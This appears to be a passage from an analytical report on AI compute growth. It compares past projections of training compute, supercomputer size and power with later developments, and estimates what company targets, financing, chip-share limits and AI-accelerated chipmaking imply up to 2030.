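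Several of the study's assumptions were much further off. It projected about 30 gigawatts of AI capacity in the United States by 2030. All chips sold by the end of 2026 would need roughly 49 gigawatts, and if the United States has 70% of that capacity, it will reach 34 gigawatts four years early. TSMC's packaging capacity grew almost fivefold in two years, slightly faster than the top of the study's range. Epoch AI also thought wafer supply was unlikely to be the main limit, but N3 wafers were in short supply by 2026.

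The study overestimated how much compute one training run would get. It assumed a developer could use 80% of its compute for its largest run. If Astra's training took 100 days with chips at 40% of their peak speed, it needed the equivalent of 140,000 to 270,000 H100s, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. That is 8% to 16% of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 served customers. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs.

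These errors partly cancel because the industry has more compute than the study projected, but the largest run uses a smaller share of it than projected. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations therefore looks feasible, but a laboratory may prefer to use the chips to serve paying customers and run smaller experiments.

Epoch AI also found that longer training runs accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Developers have little room left to extend runs, so growth could slow after 2027 unless they use more chips per run.

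### The 2025 projection for a single site

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) extrapolated a different trend, the performance of leading AI supercomputers. In its dataset of 500 systems, that performance had grown 2.5-fold a year since 2019. The number of chips and the performance per chip had each grown 1.6-fold a year, hardware cost 1.9-fold and power demand 2-fold.

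In March 2025 the leading system was xAI's first Colossus, which had 200,000 chips, used about 300 megawatts of power and cost $7 billion in hardware. If the trends continued, the leading system of June 2030 would have 2 million chips, need 9 gigawatts and cost $200 billion, plus another $90 billion for the buildings. Pilz and colleagues thought the industry could manage the chips and the money, but power would probably be the main obstacle.

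The table compares their projections for 2026 and 2027 with Colossus 2. The number of chips for Colossus 2 is based on each chip being equal to 2.3 H100s, like Nvidia's B200. Its hardware cost is based on $38 billion per gigawatt, less $10 billion for buildings.

| | Projection for June 2026 | Projection for June 2027 | Colossus 2, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 500,000 | 1 million | 1.5 million |
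| Chips | 300,000 | 500,000 | about 650,000 |
| Power | 600 megawatts | 1 gigawatt | 1.2 gigawatts, before cooling |
| Hardware cost | $14 billion | $25 billion | about $35 billion |

Colossus 2 was already ahead of the June 2027 projection on every measure. Pilz and colleagues included government systems, which had grown more slowly than company systems. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which is equivalent to growing 2.3-fold a year.

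Pilz and colleagues project that the largest site will have 3 million H100-equivalents and draw 2 gigawatts in June 2028. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January of that year. The 9 gigawatts projected for 2030 look less likely, because the largest sites now under construction point to about 6 by the end of that year. But a site with less power could still reach the projected performance of 20 million H100-equivalents. Google's planned Cedar Rapids site would provide 4.3 million per gigawatt, and at that rate 20 million would need less than 5 gigawatts. This may slightly understate the power needed, because the projection counts 16-bit operations and some newer chips improve more at 8-bit.

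### What company targets would cost

Companies sometimes meet ambitious targets when construction is already under way. In May 2026, SpaceX was aiming for about 1.4 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2, and it had 1.5 million by late November. OpenAI has forecast internally that its capacity will reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025. If outside forecasts of 5 to 6 gigawatts for the end of 2026 are right, OpenAI will have to roughly double its capacity in 2027 to meet its forecast.

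OpenAI's target of a gigawatt a week is far more ambitious. It amounts to 52 gigawatts a year, or 27 times everything OpenAI had at the end of 2025. At Patel's estimate of about $50 billion a gigawatt, this would cost

52 × $50 billion = $2.6 trillion a year

and the 200 gigawatts a year that lithography might allow by 2030 would cost $10 trillion. At Colossus 2's $38 billion a gigawatt, the totals would be $2 trillion and $7.6 trillion. The table assumes world output of about $120 trillion a year.

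| | Trillion dollars a year | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, August 2026 | 0.1 | 0.1% |
| AI capital spending, 2026 | about 1 | 0.8% |
| One gigawatt a week | 2.6 | 2% |
| AI capital spending in 2030, if it grows 70% a year | 8.4 | 7% |
| 200 gigawatts a year | 10 | 8% |

Adding a gigawatt a week would be less extreme for the whole industry than for one company. The world is adding roughly 27 gigawatts in 2026 and would add nearly 50 in 2027 if chip sales kept growing 2.5-fold. Capital spending would have to grow only 27% a year to reach $2.6 trillion by 2030, much less than the recent 70%. If it kept growing 70% a year, it would approach the cost of 200 gigawatts by 2030. Extending the recent trend therefore means assuming that spending will reach close to a tenth of world output.

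If each gigawatt stays in use for five years, building 52 gigawatts a year eventually leaves 260 in operation. At an annual rent of $10 billion to $13 billion per gigawatt, customers would have to pay $2.6 trillion to $3.4 trillion a year. That is 4% to 6% of the world's total pay for labour, which Epoch AI puts at about $60 trillion a year. Building 200 gigawatts a year would eventually require 17% to 22%. The lower range is conceivable if AI becomes a normal expense for most office work. The higher range would require AI to do a large part of the world's work or to make the world much richer.

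### Financing after the share sell-off

The large cloud companies have paid for much of the expansion from their own profits, but Epoch AI notes that capital spending now takes up most of their operating profits. Further rapid growth will therefore depend more on lenders and shareholders.

Patel describes how quickly investors can lose confidence. In the second half of 2025, they doubted that OpenAI could pay for the capacity it had ordered. Shares in its suppliers Oracle and CoreWeave fell sharply, and for about four months other suppliers refused to sign new contracts with OpenAI. Those suppliers changed their minds after OpenAI raised $110 billion. In April 2026, Axios cited a Bloomberg report that demand for OpenAI's shares had weakened because of its heavy spending, while investors gave Anthropic credit for its discipline.

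So far, the effect of the autumn 2026 sell-off is harder to measure. The cloud companies won't report their fourth-quarter spending until early 2027, and much of the equipment arriving now was financed before shares fell. The rise in H100 rents during November doesn't make the effect clear, because either tighter credit or strong demand could have caused it.

Higher interest rates alone would do limited damage. Suppose a developer borrows the full $50 billion for a gigawatt and repays it in equal instalments over five years. The yearly payment is $11.8 billion at 5.75% interest, the rate on most of the protected debt for Anthropic's TPUs, and $12.7 billion at 8.5%, the rate lenders charged without protection. At 15% it would be $14.9 billion, 26% more than at 5.75%. Income of $25 billion or more from renting out the compute on short contracts could easily cover this. It would be much more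 serious if lenders refused to lend at any interest rate, especially for neoclouds and laboratories without large profits.

### When the laboratories run out of room

Epoch AI points out that leading laboratories can grow faster than the industry only while they take a larger share of its chips. If a laboratory starts with a share s of the world's compute and grows by a factor of l a year while the total grows by w, its share after t years is

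s × (l / w)ᵗ

OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration, their share reaches 80% within five years if the world's total triples every year, or in three years if the total grows only 2.5-fold a year.

If several laboratories expand their compute faster than the world total grows, they will run out of available chips sooner than one laboratory would alone. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceX 0.6 million. Together they used 6.1 million, about 38% of the roughly 16 million in operation. If all five quadrupled their compute every year while the world total grew 2.5-fold a year, they would need every AI chip in the world by early 2028.

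Recent growth at individual companies is a poor guide to the industry's future. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and was spending at an annual rate of almost $40 billion by the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic could grow this fast because it started with a tiny share of the market.

Once the labs have most of the chips, they can sustain their growth only if the whole industry's compute quadruples every year. AI chips deliver 49% more performance per dollar each year, so spending would have to grow 4 / 1.49 = 2.7-fold annually. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would pass $7 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030, about a sixth of today's world output.

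A single training run has more room to grow. Astra's run used less than 1% of the world's AI compute, and a laboratory can give its next run a larger share of its chips. The record for training compute could therefore keep rising quickly for a few years after growth in the laboratories' total compute slows, but this would leave less compute for customers and other research.

### How differences in growth rates compound

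The annual growth rates in published forecasts differ widely, partly because they measure different things. The computing power of chips sold is growing about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI expected the supply of tokens from a fixed model to grow 3.4-fold, and the number of tokens served has recently grown tenfold. The table shows the result of applying each rate to the 53 million H100-equivalents expected by the end of 2026. The power column assumes that every chip is as efficient as those planned for Cedar Rapids.

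| Annual growth | Growth over four years | H100-equivalents at the end of 2030 | Power needed (gigawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 39-fold | 2.1 billion | 480 |
| 3.4-fold | 134-fold | 7.1 billion | 1,650 |
| 10-fold | 10,000-fold | 530 billion | 123,000 |

The world generates about 3,600 gigawatts of electricity on average. Meeting the first forecast would take 13% of that, the second almost half, and the third 34 times the world's total. Even the first forecast is higher than the evidence on power and lithography supports.

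The uncertainty within any one growth estimate also compounds over time. Epoch AI's January 2026 estimate of growth in chip sales had a 90% confidence interval of 2.7- to 4.1-fold a year. Over four years, that range widens to between 53-fold and 283-fold. A single-number forecast for 2030 therefore implies far more precision than forecasters have.

### If AI speeds up chipmaking

*AI in 2030* lists automated research and development among the most credible reasons growth could depart from its trend. AI could design better chips, or help companies build factories faster. The effect by 2030 depends on how soon the improvements reach production.

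Suppose AI raises the growth of compute per wafer from 40% to 100% a year, starting with designs begun in 2027. Companies settle most designs one to three years ahead, and production takes several more months, so the better chips might sell in large numbers from the end of 2028. By the end of 2030, two years of faster improvement would make chips about twice as powerful as they would otherwise be ((2 / 1.4)² ≈ 2). Sales of computing power would then grow about 80-fold over four years instead of 39-fold, or 3.0-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold.

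Faster construction could matter more. If a fab took 18 months to build instead of three years, its chips would arrive 18 months earlier. With 2.5-fold annual growth, supply on a given date could be almost four times as large, but only if EUV tools, memory and electricity also arrived earlier. AI would therefore also have to speed up production of the mirrors in EUV tools, and of turbines and electrical transformers.

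There is little direct evidence for either possibility yet. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre still takes about two years to build. Chip performance per dollar hardly improved until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as Blackwell chips took over the market. Because progress comes in jumps like this, a lasting acceleration would be hard to recognise from a single new generation of chips.

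The argument for a much larger effect comes mainly from economic theory. Epoch AI notes that in standard models, economic growth could speed up tenfold or more if AI replaced most or all human labour. That labour includes building fabs and installing machines, so software alone wouldn't be enough. *AI in 2030* forecasts that physical work in science will advance less than digital work by the end of the decade. Before 2030, AI is therefore more likely to increase the output of existing chips, through better software, than to multiply the number of new ones.
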